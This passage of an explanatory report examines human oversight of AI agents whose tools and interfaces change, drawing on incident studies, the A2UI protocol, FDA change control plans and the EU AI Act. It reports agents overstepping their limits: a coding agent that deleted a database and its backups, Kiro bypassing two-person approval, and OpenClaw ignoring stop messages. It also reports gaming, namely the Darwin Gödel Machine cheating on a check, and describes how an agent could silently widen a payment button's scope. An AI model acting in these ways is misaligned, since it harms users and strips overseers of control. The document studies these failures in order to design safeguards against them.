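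Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and logs would help, but they are less confident than others that these will solve the problem, because explanations take attention to read, can be wrong, and can make people too trusting. In the cover-letter experiment, people who learned how an AI writing assistant worked were no better at avoiding its mistakes.

The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once developers make AI systems reliably follow human intentions. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has shown this yet, and that training on users' preferences may reward agreeable answers instead. Their first point is enough for now, because people already using OpenClaw need a way to stop it.

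They suggest many remedies. Users could write down their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or review a finished batch of related changes instead of approving each step. Employers could rotate reviewers, give them breaks, and plant known errors to test whether reviewers catch them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring can turn into workplace surveillance. The remedies for employers also do little for someone using an assistant at home, who has no colleagues to share the reviewing.

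### What 695 failures have in common

Wang and colleagues looked at what happens when oversight fails. They searched two public databases of AI incidents, checked 950 possible cases against news reports, and kept 695 in which something went wrong between an AI system and the people using or encountering it. They sorted these into 12 kinds of failure, and an incident could belong to more than one.

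They also divided the incidents by autonomy. In low-autonomy cases, a person was involved at every step, as in a chatbot conversation. In high-autonomy cases, the system did some of the work by itself. Seven of the 12 kinds are most directly relevant to oversight.

| What went wrong | Low autonomy (453 incidents) | High autonomy (242 incidents) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent went beyond what the user had delegated | 170 (38%) | 91 (38%) |
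| Nobody noticed an error before it had further effects | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
| The user couldn't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 45 (10%) | 36 (15%) |
| The failure was visible, but too late to prevent | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person failed | 25 (6%) | 17 (7%) |
| Permission spread beyond its original purpose | 16 (4%) | 28 (12%) |
| The user came to depend on the system | 49 (11%) | 5 (2%) |

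All 12 kinds of failure occurred at both levels. Wang and colleagues conclude that autonomy mostly changes the form a failure takes. For example, a chatbot that exceeds its instructions gives a strange answer, while an agent can buy something the user didn't ask for. They think that what people can see, stop and undo depends heavily on how the agent is set up, so a better model won't fix everything.

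The percentages cover only reported incidents, so they don't measure how often each failure happens, and Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the differences. Journalists are more likely to write about a deleted database than a harmless mistake. The difference in late interventions is also partly due to the definitions, since a person who takes part in every step has more chances to intervene. When the researchers checked a sample of the records their search had passed over, 8.2% belonged in the study. This suggests they missed about 230 incidents, though none in the sample needed a new category.

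The incidents give little direct support to Mitchell and colleagues' claim about declining skills. Only five of the high-autonomy cases involved dependence. In one, a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot for months had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes it was engaged on his fatal trip. But a slow loss of skill rarely makes the news by itself, so incident databases are a poor place to look for it.

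Two incidents show the risk of giving agents broad permissions. A coding agent working for a company called PocketOS had an access token meant for managing web domains. The token also allowed deletion, and the agent used it to delete the company's main database and its backups in about nine seconds. Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's access rights when it took on a bug fix. It deleted and recreated part of a system, which would normally have needed two people's approval, and a cloud service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours.

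None of the 12 categories is specifically about agents that change their own tools. The two closest are permissions that outgrow their purpose and behaviour that drifts over time. An edited "tidy-inbox" would fit both.

### Approving something that can change

Wang and colleagues warn that the one action that matters may have no approval step, or that users may approve it without checking. A tool that changes after approval adds another problem, because even a user who read the prompt carefully may not have agreed to what the tool does now.

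One solution is to tie approval to the tool's contents instead of its name, using a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop* describes a similar process. When an agent writes or revises a skill this way, OpenClaw saves the new text as a proposal, along with hashes, the state of an automatic scan and the information needed to undo the change. The proposal becomes a working skill only when it is applied, and if the approval policy is set to "pending", OpenClaw asks the user before the agent can apply it.

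The new "tidy-inbox" would have arrived as a proposal, and a user who read it could have seen that "archive" had become "delete". But this protects the user only if every change goes through the same process. Bau Lab's agents can edit their instruction files directly, so even if a user had to approve each skill, the agents could still change their standing rules.

It also creates more prompts. If an assistant has 20 skills and revises each one twice a month, the user gets 40 requests a month, and perhaps one of them gives a skill new powers. By the time that request arrives, the user may have approved dozens of spelling corrections and slightly faster searches. Asking about every change would make approval fatigue worse, but if the assistant never asked, the user would have no chance to reject the dangerous change.

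The assistant could ask the user only when a new version can do something the old one couldn't, such as delete messages or open another account. It could apply minor edits automatically and keep a record for the user to check later. This works only if something outside the skill enforces the limits, because a skill is largely written instructions for a language model to follow with whatever access it has. For example, the email service could give "tidy-inbox" permission to archive but not to delete. If an edited version then tried to delete a receipt, the attempt would fail and the assistant would ask the user whether to allow deletion.

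Even a perfect record of the file can't guarantee that the agent will behave the same way, because its model, memory or other instructions may change. Yue's instruction disappeared without anyone editing a skill, so checking a skill's hash would not have revealed the loss.

For actions that are hard to reverse, it is safer to ask the user for approval just before the action and to show what it will do. "Move 214 messages to the trash?" is more informative than "Run tidy-inbox?", and it is accurate whichever version of the skill produced the request. The email service should issue the prompt, because an agent can lose the rule when a conversation gets too long. The service could also let an agent trash up to 20 messages an hour without approval. Yue would then have lost at most 20 before she reached her computer, and small jobs would need no prompt.

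She also needed a stop button that didn't depend on the agent reading a message. Wang and colleagues found that people who regained control generally did so from outside the conversation. Some went to another device, and in one case police unplugged a smart speaker that was playing loud music at 2 a.m. An email service could let users cut off an agent's access from their phones.

Users will still approve some things by mistake, so they need a way to undo them. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive could bring back an earlier version of a tool, but restoring the old "tidy-inbox" would not bring back a deleted receipt. An email service can keep deleted messages for 30 days and refuse any agent's request to empty the trash.

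## A2UI: generated screens limited to approved components

When nothing in its library fitted a request, Penny could write the code for a new widget. An agent that uses A2UI (Agent-to-User Interface), an open protocol from Google, sends a description of the screen instead of code. The user's app draws the screen with its own components, such as buttons and text fields. In *A2UI 1.0*, Motwani (2026) announced the first stable version on 11 November 2026 and named Atlassian, Bloomberg and ByteDance among the companies building with it.

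Google designed A2UI partly for screens that cross what *Introducing A2UI* calls trust boundaries, such as when an airline's booking agent needs to show a form inside another company's chat app. The chat app's developers would be unwise to run code from an agent they don't control, but they can safely accept a list of components to display.

The components on a generated screen must come from a catalogue that the app and the agent share. According to A2UI's *Catalogs*, a catalogue can contain components, functions (such as one that formats a price) and written guidance for the language model. The basic catalogue has 18 components and 14 functions, and companies can replace it with their own. An airline might add a flight card that must have a flight number, may have a fare, and can appear only inside a column or list.

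### A payment form, from message to screen

Suppose the bill-paying assistant used A2UI with the basic catalogue. In March, it would send a message creating a "surface", an area of the screen for its form. The message would list some lines of text and a button, which might look like this:

```
{
  "id": "approve_button",
  "component": "Button",
  "child": "approve_label",
  "action": {
    "event": {
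      "name": "pay_this_bill",
      "context": {"amount": {"@path": "/bill/amount"}}
    }
  }
}
```

The "child" is a separate piece of text that reads "Approve". The "@path" tells the app where to find the amount in the form's data. A2UI's *v1.0 Protocol Specification* (2025) sets out what happens next:

1. **Validation:** A program checks the message against the catalogue. If the assistant had asked for a countdown timer, which the basic catalogue doesn't have, or put a number where an ID belongs, the check would fail. The model would get an error message identifying the faulty field and could try again.
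2. **Display:** The app finds the component named "root", follows the references from it to the other components, and draws them all in its own style.
3. **Response:** When the user presses the button, the app sends the assistant the event's name, the amount, the time and the button's ID.
4. **Update:** The assistant can send a new amount without touching the components. It can also change a component by sending a new version with the same ID.

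In April, the assistant could send the same button with the event name "pay_all_bills". It would pass validation because an event's name can be any text. The app would redraw the form, which would look exactly as it had in March.

An update message must identify the surface and list the components, but it doesn't have to include a reason or mark what changed. Developers can attach extra information, such as audit tags, but apps ignore tags they don't recognise.

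### What validation catches

| What the agent tries to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Run its own code in the app | Blocked, unless developers have put a component that runs code in the catalogue |
| Show a control that isn't in the catalogue | Blocked |
| Open a web page when the user hasn't pressed anything | Blocked |
| Leave out a warning | Allowed, unless the warning is part of a component |
| Change a button's event but keep its label | Allowed |
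| Remove "Cancel" from its own form | Allowed |
| Give a screen reader different words from those on the button | Allowed |

The blocked actions are serious, so blocking them is an advantage over letting a model write arbitrary code. The protection still depends on developers' choices. A2UI's *Defining Your Own Catalog* tells them to register only components they trust and to check the properties that agents supply.

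The screen-reader gap comes from a feature that lets developers describe buttons that show only an icon. A2UI requires apps to read out the agent's description in place of the visible label, so a blind user could hear "Approve this bill" when the button on the screen says "Approve all bills".

A2UI also doesn't control what the assistant does after the user presses a button. Even if the April form were identical to the March one, including the event name, the assistant could start treating "pay_this_bill" as permission to pay every bill. Only the bank or the payment software can prevent this, for example by accepting each approval for only one payment of the amount shown.

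Motwani illustrates A2UI with an assistant for someone who wakes up ill. The assistant could offer, on one screen, to book a doctor, move meetings and order soup, and it would send nothing until the user confirmed. But developers would have to build that confirmation step themselves, because A2UI doesn't require it.

Larger components can close some of these gaps. A bank could replace the basic button with a payment panel that always shows the company, the account number, the amount and how long the approval lasts. The assistant could fill in the panel but couldn't remove any of these details. But developers have to anticipate what users will need to see. If they left out the account number, the assistant couldn't add it to the panel, even when a user needed it to spot a fraudulent bill.

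Approved components can also make the information on a screen easier to check. Motwani reports that Alation, a data company, uses A2UI for charts that can show the database query and the figures behind them. A user who doubts a sales total can look up where it came from.

### Checking a model's choices against the data

*shinygenui*, a package for the programming language R, uses the same approach on a smaller scale. Xiao (2026) describes a data explorer in which users ask questions in a chat and a language model adds charts and other components to a canvas. Developers write the components and specify the settings each one accepts.

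The permitted settings can depend on the data. If a table has columns for weight and fuel economy, and the model tries to chart "reliability", shinygenui rejects the request and sends the model the reason. Checking only that the column name was text would have missed this mistake. But the check can't detect when a real column doesn't answer the user's question. If someone asks which car is cheapest to run and the model plots weight, the chart will still appear.

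Xiao's package also records successful changes to the canvas, so users can restore an earlier interface without asking the model to write it again. That would help the person who asked ChatGPT for the same retirement calculator twice and got two different formulas. But restoring an interface resets sliders and other inputs to their defaults. If the user had moved an inflation slider from 0% to 2%, the restored calculator would show a different balance until they moved it back to 2%.

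### Showing users the data model

In *Generative and Malleable User Interfaces with Generative and Evolving Task-Driven Data Model*, Cao, Jiang and Xia (2025) wanted to let users revise a generated interface themselves. They argue that generated code makes this difficult because a small request can produce a very different program and users can't see how their words led to the result.

The prototype Jelly starts by writing a data model, which lists the things a task involves, their properties and how they depend on each other. It then uses predefined patterns to turn this into a screen. For example, a woman planning a dinner party tells Jelly that she and a guest are vegan. Jelly adds "dietary restrictions" to every guest and "dietary suitability" to every dish, then flags unsuitable dishes. She can open the data model to see how the interface works and change it.

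A payment assistant could use the same idea by giving each approval a property called "covers". In April, its value would change from "this bill" to "all future bills", which is much easier to spot than a change in code. But the user would have to open the data model to see it, and the payment software would have to enforce that value. Cao and colleagues asked people to complete open-ended tasks and compare Jelly with ordinary apps and chatbots, but did not test whether they would catch a harmful change.

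### GUIDE: correcting a generator before release

Designers can normally review every screen before users see it, but a generator may produce screens that no designer has seen. *GUIDE* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that approved components don't solve this problem, because a model can combine them in ways that don't fit the rest of the app. The paper's plugin for the design program Figma lets designers try out a generator and correct it.

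A designer describes a screen, and the generator produces eight versions. The designer picks one and edits it by hand. GUIDE adds the edited screen to the generator's examples, revises its written style guide and adjusts a scoring model. After release, the generator makes eight versions of each screen and uses the one with the highest score.

Twelve practitioners with 1.5 to 6 years' experience tried GUIDE on two apps each, correcting four screens per app. They then compared new screens from the original generator with screens from the one they had corrected, without knowing which was which. They chose the corrected generator's screens in 61.5% of 239 comparisons. Eight participants favoured the corrected generator overall, one favoured the original, and three were evenly split. For a digital payments app, participants chose the corrected generator's screens in only 53.3% of comparisons.

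The participants judged whether a screen matched the app's design, so their choices don't show that users would understand it better. A misleading payment form could match the bank's style perfectly. The participants also hadn't designed the apps, and two of them steered the same generator towards noticeably different styles.

One participant kept making edits that didn't appear in later screens. That is a nuisance for a colour change, but dangerous if the edit restores a missing warning. Two others suggested letting designers set lasting rules in advance, which would handle warnings better.

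Looking at samples can also miss rare faults. Each participant saw 32 versions per app (eight for each of four screens). If a generator leaves out a warning on 1% of screens, someone who looks at 32 has only a 28% chance of seeing at least one faulty screen (1 − 0.99³²). They would need to look at about 300 for a 95% chance.

### Limits on the changes themselves

Even with a good catalogue, an agent can rearrange the approved parts any number of times, so designers can also limit how an interface changes. Several of these limits draw on *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, a 2019 list of 18 guidelines by Saleema Amershi and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft. They asked 49 design practitioners to look for examples of the guidelines in 20 popular AI products. This tested whether the guidelines were clear and relevant, but not whether following them helps people catch faults.

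| Limit | Related guideline from 2019 | What it helps prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep stop and approval controls out of the model's reach | Make the AI easy to dismiss, and provide global controls | Late or missing intervention | More prompts, less flexible screens |
| Preview changes | Convey the consequences of users' actions | Wrong predictions | An extra step before each change |
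| State the reason | Make clear why the system did what it did | Outdated mental models | More to read, and the reason may be wrong |
| Log versions | Notify users about changes | Changes that leave no record | Stored personal data |
| Allow reversal | Make the AI easy to correct | Lasting harm from late intervention | Delays, and old versions to maintain |
| Limit the rate of change | Update and adapt cautiously | Outdated mental models | Slower improvements |

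The strongest evidence for keeping stop controls outside the model's control comes from real incidents. Summer Yue couldn't stop OpenClaw by sending it messages, but a 737 MAX crew could stop MCAS with a pair of switches. In A2UI, an agent can't alter the outer container of its surface but can replace everything inside it, so an app should draw its stop button outside the surface.

Approval controls also need a rule for when to appear. Chrome for Developers (2026), Google's site for web developers, recommends that agents assume a website's tools can change something unless the tools' descriptions clearly say otherwise. This default is cautious, but it may lead to many confirmation requests, and approval fatigue makes each one less useful. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, also lists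 user friction as a trade-off of securing agents.

Stopping an agent completely is often more than the user wants. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* describes smaller interventions that let the system carry on afterwards. A driver whose car is parking itself might pause it while children pass, steer it around a tree, or tell it to keep further from obstacles this time. Similarly, the electricity customer could hold the June payment or set a limit for that month without cancelling the authorisation.

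The chapter bases its argument on examples and earlier research rather than a new experiment. It adds the important condition that users must clearly notice when the automation takes over again. Degani's cruise control had no light to indicate that it had done so.

A2UI should make previews fairly easy to build, because a new form is only data until the app draws it. The app could show the April form beside the March one, with the buttons switched off, and highlight any button with a new event. The evidence for previews is indirect. The pilots in Johnson and Pritchett's experiment overlooked an accurate mode label, but the experiment didn't test whether a preview would have helped.

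The case for giving reasons is weaker, since an explanation didn't help people avoid mistakes in the cover-letter experiment. A reason may be more useful if it helps the user choose what to do. In the parking example, the driver needs to know whether the car is heading for the tree because its camera is dirty or because its software ignores trees. Cleaning the camera would fix the first problem, but with the second, the driver would have to watch the car near every tree. The app should take the reason from its records where possible, since a language model can make up a plausible one.

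Logs help most after something has gone wrong, as when researchers caught a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine cheating on a check. An app can log A2UI screens by saving the messages, but it also needs to record what the agent did after each button press. When a user presses a button, the app can send a readable description such as "Approved one bill", but the agent supplies that description, so the bank's record of the payment is better evidence. Logs of payment forms also contain names and account numbers, so someone has to protect them and decide when to delete them.

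An app with a log could restore the March form, but this wouldn't cancel the authorisation or return the money. The bank would have to let the customer cancel the authorisation, and hold unusual payments long enough for the customer to object. Holding every payment would irritate customers. Users also need to be able to reverse one change at a time, which Office 2000's menus didn't allow.

Earlier experiments offer some support for limiting the rate of change. Split menus seemed to work better when they changed less often, and workers in Bansal and colleagues' game needed time to adjust to an update.

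Designers should count uses between changes as well as days. If a toolbar and a bill-payment form both change monthly, someone who clicks the toolbar 100 times each working day has about 2,000 uses to learn each version, while someone who pays one electricity bill a month never sees the same form twice. Urgent repairs should be exempt from the limit on how often an interface can change, so that users don't have to keep a dangerous form until the next scheduled change.

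### When nobody reads the log

Previews, reasons and logs all give people more to read, and many will skip it. Even people whose job is to check an AI system's work can struggle with the volume. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes workshops with four groups of three people from psychology and computer science. Participants had 20 minutes to check the marks an AI system had given to 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer.

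Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this frustrating and ineffective. They felt better about approaches that let them concentrate on part of the work, such as borderline cases or the kinds of answer the system marked badly. Twelve participants are too few to show how common this is, and the workshops didn't establish which approach catches the most errors. Concentrating on known weaknesses works only while those weaknesses stay the same. The doctor in Bansal and colleagues' example would have kept checking the wrong patients after the update.

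Even if the user doesn't read the log, an app could use it to compare each A2UI update with the previous version and reject any that gave a button a new event but kept its old label. This would block the April button, but the assistant could get around the rule by changing "Approve" to "OK". Developers could prevent that by fixing the label for each event in advance, so that a button for "pay_all_bills" always reads "Pay all future bills automatically". The bank could then refuse to set up a standing authorisation unless the customer had pressed that button.

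## Medical devices and the EU AI Act: changes declared in advance

App developers can choose whether to limit what an agent changes on an app's screens, for example with a catalogue of approved components, but makers of AI medical devices in the United States generally need new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is slow for software that a company wants to retrain every few months, so in 2022 Congress allowed makers to describe future changes in their original application, in a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes later without applying again.

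### What a plan contains

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what the agency expects for AI devices. The FDA issued the current edition in August 2025. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, describe the same three parts in it:

- The **description of modifications** lists each planned change, the reason for it and how often updates will happen. It also states whether software will apply the changes automatically and whether every device will get the same version.
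- The **modification protocol** explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the new version and release it. It sets the pass mark for each test in advance.
- The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change, both alone and in combination with the others.

The FDA wants a plan to list a small number of specific changes that the maker can test, all of which must keep the device within its intended use. The maker also commits to dropping any change that fails its test. The FDA's guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. If the maker departs from the plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seize the device or seek a court order.

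### Fewer false alarms in intensive care

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a patient monitor for intensive care. An AI model analyses signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain the model to give fewer false alarms. The retrained model's sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, must not fall more than a set margin below the original device's.

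The FDA leaves the numbers blank. Suppose the original monitor detects 90% of emergencies and the margin is two percentage points, so the new version must detect at least 88%. In testing, it detects 89.5%. Whether that is good enough depends on the size of the test:

| Emergencies in the test | Detected | 95% confidence interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 89.5% | 87.6% to 91.4% | Fails, because the true figure could be below 88% |
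| 4,000 | 89.5% | 88.5% to 90.5% | Passes, if false alarms also fell significantly |

Because the plan fixes the margin and the statistical method beforehand, the maker can't pick more convenient ones after seeing the results.

The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the previous version. If the maker compared it only with the previous version, five updates could each lower sensitivity by 1.5 points and stay within the two-point margin, yet together reduce the share of emergencies the monitor detects from 90% to 82.5%.

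In the FDA's second scenario, retraining leaves the false-alarm rate and sensitivity unchanged, but the model can now, unexpectedly, also predict instability before it begins. The maker wants to advertise this ability but needs a new submission to do so, because the plan included no method for testing predictions. The two figures in the plan would not have revealed the new ability, but a nurse who hears the alarm needs to know whether the patient is already deteriorating or may deteriorate later.

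The FDA draws similar lines for other devices:

| Device | The plan covers | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Software that analyses skin lesions | Two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum specifications | A heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients instead of clinicians |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition, at the hospitals concerned | The same retraining, if the maker judges the results against a different standard from the one in the plan |
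| Software that finds misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays | Better detection, and more types of X-ray machine | Also flagging air around a lung |

A plan has to cover who uses the device as well as how accurate it is. The patient version of the skin software, for example, would analyse lesions much as before, but the FDA says it brings many risks that the plan did not cover.

### What users learn about a change

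The FDA recommends that makers use a device's labelling, which includes its instructions, to tell users that the device has an authorised plan and that updates may change its performance, its inputs or how they use it. After a change, makers should update the labelling to describe the change, the evidence supporting it and how well the device now performs. Users might get this information through release notes or a version history. The labelling should not describe changes that a user's version doesn't have yet, since that could mislead the user.

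Even an improvement can make a user's experience out of date. Suppose a ward's monitors used to sound 100 alarms a week, of which 10 were real. After an update, they sound 40 a week, of which 10 are real. The chance that an alarm is real has risen from 10% to 25%, but a nurse who learned on the old version may still finish another task before responding.

An appendix to the guidance lists questions for makers to consider. Can users read the new labelling before an update, or decline the update? Will the device show which version produced a result? If the maker reruns old patient data on the new model and gets a meaningfully different answer, will it tell anyone? Can the maker restore the previous version? These questions cover much of what an overseer would want to know, but the FDA doesn't require every maker to answer yes. The law does allow the FDA to require that a plan include notices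 if the device doesn't work as the plan intended.

A busy nurse may overlook a correct notice, as pilots overlooked correct mode labels. The appendix includes a question about how makers might need to address clinical usability, but lets them choose the test. A maker could have nurses who know the old monitor work a simulated shift with the new one, include an emergency among the false alarms, and time their responses. It could add a maximum response time to the plan as another pass mark.

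### The abilities that Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. Some are part of products that the EU already regulates, including many medical devices. Others have a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as marking exams, screening job applicants or deciding whether someone is likely to repay a loan.

Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while using them. As appropriate to the risk, the people in charge of oversight must have five abilities, any of which a changing interface could weaken:

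| The overseer must be able to | How a changing interface could interfere |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong | The overseer learned the limits of an earlier version |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | A polished new screen makes the output look more certain |
| Interpret its output correctly | The same alarm now means something else |
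| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | "Override" moves to a menu that the overseer never opens |
| Intervene, or stop it safely | The software hides "Stop" because nobody has used it |

The overseers are usually staff of the organisation using the system, such as nurses or loan officers. Article 14 doesn't give patients or loan applicants these abilities. The article also requires the system to be designed for oversight, so a bank can't comply just by telling staff to be careful if the software doesn't let them override its decisions.

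### When a change requires a new assessment

The maker of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment showing that the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. The Act defines such a modification as a later change that the maker didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

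Suppose bank staff use an AI system that recommends whether to approve a loan and shows its reasons alongside. The definition would probably apply to later changes like this:

| Change | Planned in the first assessment? | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the recommendation in larger type | No | No, because it doesn't affect compliance |
| Hides the reasons unless staff click on them | No | Yes, if staff can no longer interpret the recommendation properly |
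| Hides the reasons from experienced staff, after tests showed that they still caught errors | Yes | No |
| Also ranks applicants for jobs at the bank | No | Yes, because it has a new purpose |

The Act also deals directly with systems that keep learning after sale. Changes to such a system are not substantial modifications if the maker determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. That documentation must explain how the system will stay compliant as it changes, and the maker must also list the planned changes in the instructions for the organisations that use it. A loan officer could therefore find out in advance that the reasons may disappear, but the Act doesn't specifically require a notice on the day they do.

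This resembles the FDA's approach, except in who checks the plan. The FDA reviews a change control plan before the device goes on sale, but for most Annex III uses, including loan decisions, the maker carries out the conformity assessment itself. A regulator may not see the planned changes unless it later asks for the file.

### Dates after the 2026 amendments

Article 14 and the other requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for regulated products, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the main dates are now:

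| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act's other rules |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk systems in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The EU blamed the delay partly on missing technical standards, which detail how makers can comply. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, in October 2026. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the original dates.

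### A screen that a model rewrites for each nurse

Suppose the patient monitor also had a model that rearranged its screen for each nurse. If the model could show any number of the screen's 12 panels in any order, it could produce about 1.3 billion layouts without changing a word or a colour. The maker couldn't list them all in a plan, let alone test each one with nurses.

It could list the limits instead:

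1. The current alarm always appears at the top, in the same size and colour.
2. "Silence" always silences only the current alarm.
3. No vital sign disappears unless the nurse removes it.

A program could check every screen against these rules before displaying it. The maker could then test the hardest permitted screens with nurses, such as the most crowded one and the one that differs most from the screen they used the day before.

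In its guidance, the FDA accepts that devices may adapt differently to individual hospitals or patients, and may even update continuously, if the maker explains what would prompt a local change. For automatic updates, it suggests setting "boundaries or guardrails". But it still wants each change to be specific and linked to a test. "Move any panel except the alarm" might be specific enough, since a program can check it. "Improve the layout for each nurse" would not be, because it leaves out what must stay the same.

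The AI Act is less clear about whether a maker can declare planned changes as a range instead of a list. A maker that declared a range would have a reasonable case if it could show that every screen the range permits preserves the oversight abilities in Article 14. The three rules above would not be enough, because they don't mention the button that stops the system.

It is also unclear whether a new screen counts as a change to the device. If the model stays fixed, the maker could argue that the screens are just its output, like the numbers on a chart. The FDA would then need to judge the full range of screens in the original application, and the change control plan would not apply. If the model learned from each nurse's habits, the rules on automatic changes would apply more directly, though the nurse could face the same unfamiliar screen in either case.

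The 2026 amendments add another complication in Europe. AI in a regulated product can count as high-risk if it is a "safety component". The European Union now explains that this term excludes AI intended solely for purposes such as user assistance, convenience or automation, and that the maker determines the intended purpose. A company might therefore describe a layout tool as a convenience, even though the layout affects whether someone sees a warning. That description would be hard to defend for a tool that arranges alarms in intensive care, but easier for one that tidies a machine's control panel and in doing so moves a warning off the first page.

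### What regulators, makers and critics want

Regulators are adopting change control plans more widely. *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalised principles for using them. But the FDA is still deciding how to handle generative AI devices. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper (FDA, 2026) asking for advice on judging the risks of such devices, evaluating them before sale and monitoring them afterwards. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments, with widely varying advice.

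Brown and Szewczyk, lawyers whose firm advises device makers, say that a plan can considerably shorten the time it takes companies to bring improvements to market. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports judging generative AI devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do, but wants the FDA to refine this approach. It warns that rules that are too strict or too lax could delay patients' access to useful tools or discourage investment.

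Those two measures are sensible, but they could miss the problem with the rewritten screen, because a layout tool doesn't treat patients and each screen it produces may be accurate. The danger comes from the difference between today's screen and the one the nurse remembers. Regulators could also measure how much a device changes from one use to the next.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments are "more cosmetic than real", delaying the rules without fixing them. The EU says the amendments simplify compliance without reducing protection. That may be true once the requirements apply, but the delay leaves people who oversee loan software without Article 14's protection for another 16 months.

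### Which assistants these rules cover

Most consumer assistants, such as those that pay bills, clear an inbox or build a retirement calculator, fall outside both sets of duties. The FDA's plans apply only to software that counts as a medical device, generally because its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Article 14 covers only high-risk systems.

The intended use matters more than the technology:

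| System | FDA device rules | Article 14, once it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that suggests a weekend exercise plan | Normally no | Normally no |
| App that a company sells for detecting skin cancer | Yes | Yes, if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it |
| Assistant that pays household bills | No | Normally no |
| System that decides whether a person can have a loan | No | Yes |
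| System that marks students' exams | No | Yes |

A company can also bring a general-purpose assistant under the high-risk rules by giving it a new purpose. For example, an employer that sets up a chatbot to rank job applicants may take on the duties of a maker.

The AI Act does impose some duties on companies that offer consumer chatbots. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that the Act's transparency obligations have generally applied since 2 August 2026. These obligations usually require companies to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, but don't require companies to tell them when the AI starts behaving differently.

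The closest thing to a general duty to announce changes is in EU consumer law. The 2019 Digital Content Directive requires a company to inform customers clearly when it changes a digital service beyond what is needed to keep it working as agreed. The contract must also allow the change and give a valid reason for it. If the change makes the service worse for the customer in more than a minor way, the company must explain it reasonably far in advance. The customer can then cancel free of charge within 30 days, unless the company lets them keep the old version at no extra cost, a form of version pinning.

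If the bill-paying assistant came from a software company in the EU, its user might have had a right to advance notice of the April form. The company could reply that automatic payment was an improvement, which required only a clear message at the time, and that the line of text above the button was that message. The directive excludes financial services, which have their own rules, so it might not apply if a bank provided the assistant.
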